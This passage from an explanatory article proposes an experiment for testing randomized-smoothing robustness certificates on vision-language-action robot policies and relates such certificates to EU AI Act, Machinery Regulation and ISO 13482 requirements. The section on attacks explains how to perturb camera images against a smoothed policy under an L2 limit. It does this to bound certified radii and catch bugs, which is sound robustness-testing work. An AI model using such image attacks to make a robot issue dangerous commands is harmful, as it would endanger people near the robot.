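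This objection is strongest for continuous actions, where every movement can be slightly off. For a command policy, chaining certificates rules out drift caused by altered images only if CERTIFY never abstains during the run. Single-frame tests don't measure how often runs meet that condition, so an experiment also needs complete runs.

Such an experiment could fit well in RobustifAI, the EU project that funded Seferis and colleagues' paper. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it runs for three years and has 18 partners and a budget of around €9 million. It aims to develop a method for designing and deploying robust generative AI, with a focus on systems in which people and machines work together. Its plans include building human needs into neural models, combining those models with symbolic techniques, and helping systems adapt to changes in users and surroundings.

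The CORDIS description mentions service robots only as a subject of other EU projects to which RobustifAI will contribute. Chalmers' *RobustifAI* page gives the project's dates as 2025 to 2028 and names Chih-Hong Cheng, one of the paper's authors, as the university's contact. The page listed no publications when Chalmers last updated it in January 2026. Neither page describes a robot experiment.

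### The missing experiment

The experiment could start in a simulator, with a VLA policy whose decoder can output only a fixed list of commands, such as the 20 actions of SPOC. The developer would prepare a version for each of three noise levels, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, by training on noisy images or adding a denoiser. A policy that receives a blank image would serve as a control. If it does almost as well as the others, the tasks don't test whether the robot uses its camera.

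1. Let each smoothed policy carry out 200 household tasks without an attack, using 100 votes per decision. Record task success, abstentions and safety violations, and run the base policy on the same tasks.
2. Take ten frames from each of 100 runs: five at random and five from within two decisions of a change of command. Report the two groups separately.
3. Add 200 pairs of frames that are identical except that one has a person in the robot's path.
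4. Label the acceptable and dangerous commands for every frame before looking at any votes.
5. Run CERTIFY on every frame with 100 samples to choose the candidate and 1,000 new samples to certify it.
6. Attack some of the same frames to find out how far the certified radii are from the true ones.

The frames should come from the policy's own runs because a recording of an expert leaves out the awkward positions that a worse driver gets into. The path-finding study had the same problem in training. However, policies that take different routes see different frames, so the developer should also certify all the policies on one shared set of frames before comparing their radii.

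A simulator makes labelling much easier because it can return to the exact state in which a frame was captured, try each command, and let a planner complete the task from there. The developer could call a command acceptable if it adds at most a metre to the route, and dangerous if it brings the robot within half a metre of a person. People should check a sample of the labels, because a planner may miss problems such as rude or alarming behaviour.

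The pairs test whether the policy responds to the person. A pair counts as correct only if the robot stops when the person is present and drives on when the person is absent, with both commands certified at the required radius, so the policy that always drives forward would score zero.

The experiment is feasible because it would take about six days on one machine with four GPUs, not counting the attacks. At the speed Seferis and colleagues measured for LLaVA, certifying 1,400 frames at three noise levels would take about 48 hours. The smoothed runs would take another 93 hours if each task needs 200 decisions.

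### Attacks as an upper limit on the true radius

A certificate gives a lower limit on how much change the smoothed policy can withstand, and a successful attack gives an upper limit. If CERTIFY returns 0.36 for a frame and an attack of size 0.90 changes the command, the true radius is between 0.36 and 0.90. Failed attacks don't give an upper limit, because a better attack might still succeed.

The attack has to target the smoothed policy, because an image that fools the base policy once may not change the vote over noisy copies. At each step, the attacker draws a few dozen noisy copies and finds which pixel changes would most increase the average probability of another command. The attacker then changes the image that way, keeps the total L2 change below a limit, and repeats. If the attack seems to work, the developer runs PREDICT on the attacked image with fresh noise and counts a success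 only if PREDICT returns a different command. The next attempt uses a smaller limit.

Running an attack from several random starting points is worthwhile. In the path-finding study, running one of the attacks from five starting points instead of one and keeping the worst result lowered success rates by another 3 to 8 percentage points.

But that study's attacks can't test its certificates, because the attacks limit the change to each value, while the certificates cover changes up to a total L2 size. The attacks can change each of the 75 grid values by up to 0.20, which allows a total L2 change of 1.73. That is about 12 times 0.141, the largest average radius the study could certify for a usable policy. An attack that changed all 75 values equally could change each by only 0.016 to stay within that radius.

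Attacks can also reveal programming errors. With α at 0.001, CERTIFY should return at most 1.4 false certificates on average for 1,400 frames. If attacks change the command inside the certified radius on ten frames, the most likely explanation is a bug, such as drawing the noise on one scale and reporting the radius on another.

If the simulated results are good, the next step would be to test the policy on a physical robot, using software to alter the image between the camera and the policy. Printed stickers would not test the certificate, because they change the image far more than it covers.

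### Robustness certificates and product certification

Product certification concerns the whole robot, including its brakes, battery, instructions and emergency stop. A company that advertises a "certified robot" because its policy has certified radii would mislead its customers, since a smoothing certificate concerns only one command on one image.

Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU must pass a conformity assessment before they can use the CE mark, as *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) explains. The assessment covers risk management, data, record keeping and human oversight, among other things. Whether these duties apply to a service robot depends on its use and on AI's role in its safety. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start dates of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's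 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Tamponi and colleagues point out that it sets no metrics or thresholds, so no particular certified radius guarantees compliance. The Act leaves the details to technical standards. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote in November 2025, the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted gave a general overview of methods for neural networks. A further part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, was expected to add tests and metrics.

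Tamponi and colleagues suggest that a robustness claim should state what must stay stable and under which changes. A smoothing certificate specifies both, since it states that the command stays the same under any image change below a given L2 size. Article 15 also calls for protection against inputs designed to make a model fail, so the certificate could be useful evidence of protection against one kind of attack. The developer would still need other evidence of robustness to glare, dirt on the lens, unfamiliar rooms and false instructions.

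The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, addresses the physical risks more directly. It requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard, where the circumstances call for it. A certificate could support the claim that small changes to the camera data won't make the robot drive forward. The manufacturer would also have to show that larger changes can't cause harm, perhaps by adding a separate distance sensor that stops the robot.

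ISO 13482, a safety standard first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots. Manufacturers who follow it must identify hazards, including wrong autonomous decisions, and reduce the risks. Certified accuracy is more relevant here than the certified radius alone, because a robot that reliably makes the same wrong decision is still hazardous.

Evidence from smoothing also applies only to the policy that was tested. Even a little additional training creates a new base policy, and the old vote counts don't apply to it. Li and colleagues warn that updates after deployment can make previously safe behaviour unsafe. The manufacturer would have to repeat the certification and the task runs for every update, and keep the earlier results to check whether the new version had become worse at stopping for people.
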